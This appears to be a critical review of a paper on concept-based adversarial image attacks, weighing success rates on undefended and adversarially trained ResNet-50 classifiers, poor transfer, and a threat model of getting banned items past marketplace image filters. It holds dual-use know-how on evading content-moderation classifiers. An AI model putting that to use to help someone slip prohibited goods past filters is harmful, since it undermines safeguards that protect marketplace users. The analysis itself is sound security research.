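The main experiment used an undefended network. An attacker who has the weights of such a network doesn't need a new image, because Carlini and Wagner's imperceptible perturbations already succeeded every time. The 97.82% result therefore shows that the attack beats other visible attacks, but not that it beats imperceptible ones.

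The adversarially trained ResNet-50 is a better test, and the concept-based attack still succeeded on 94.23% of attempts. But the paper doesn't report this network's training budget or robust accuracy, and it includes no pixel attack on the network for comparison. The network may not have been very robust. DiffAttack fooled it 81.79% of the time, while Fazlija's group, using different pictures and settings, reported 45.2% against a ResNet-50 trained at 4/255.

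The result also fits the explanation poorly. If robust training moves the victim distribution away from the neighbourhood of any single image, the single-image version should do worse on the robust network, but it did about equally well on both (59.23% and 61.28%). Either the network was too weak to show the effect, or the overlap is small for some other reason, such as the generator's bias toward realistic pictures. Running the concept-based attack with full access to one of the leading robust ImageNet models would settle the matter, but nobody seems to have done so.

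The attack mostly fails without access to the weights of the model being attacked. Zhang and colleagues gave other classifiers the images computed on the undefended ResNet-50 and counted a success if the target label was among the top five. On three defended models, the aggressive version succeeded 3.72%, 5.00% and 6.41% of the time, compared with about 0.5% by chance. It made the target label the top answer at most 1.41% of the time. These models aren't among the strongest defences, and one comes from work that used adversarial examples mainly to improve accuracy on ordinary images.

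Defences explain little of this failure, because the attack also transferred badly to five undefended networks, with top-five rates between 3.97% and 11.54%. The attack picks pictures that exploit the weaknesses of one classifier, and another classifier has different weaknesses. Zhang and colleagues point out that attacks which transfer well often draw visible features of the target class into the picture. That would help here too, but adding an airliner's features to a corgi would partly change the corgi's identity.

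### Who could use it, and how to stop it

These attacks require the attacker to be free to choose the picture. Zhang and colleagues give the example of someone advertising a banned item, such as a particular model of gun, on a marketplace that filters images. Buyers need to recognise the item, but they don't care about the background or the camera angle. The attacks don't help someone who wants to repost a specific banned photograph or get an existing scan past a medical classifier.

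Even the gun seller has simpler options. The seller only needs the filter to miss the gun, not mistake it for a particular other object, and can photograph it in different ways until one picture gets through. The concept-based attack requires the filter's weights or a very similar model. It also takes about eight hours on a high-end graphics card to learn each object, then 75 seconds per picture. DiffAttack takes 12 seconds per picture and needs no training. The extra effort makes sense if the attacker has to fool a known classifier many times with the same object, since the object only has to be learned once.

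Existing guarantees don't cover this attack. Two photographs of the same dog from different sides are much further apart than any certified radius.

Zhang and colleagues suggest, but did not test, training classifiers on concept-based examples, which would somewhat reduce accuracy on clean images, and using detectors of AI-generated images. Generating a million training images at 75 seconds each would occupy one graphics card for more than two years. A detector needs less computation and doesn't depend on which label the attacker wants. But an attacker who knows the detector can include it in the search for adversarial images, as Budhkar's group did.
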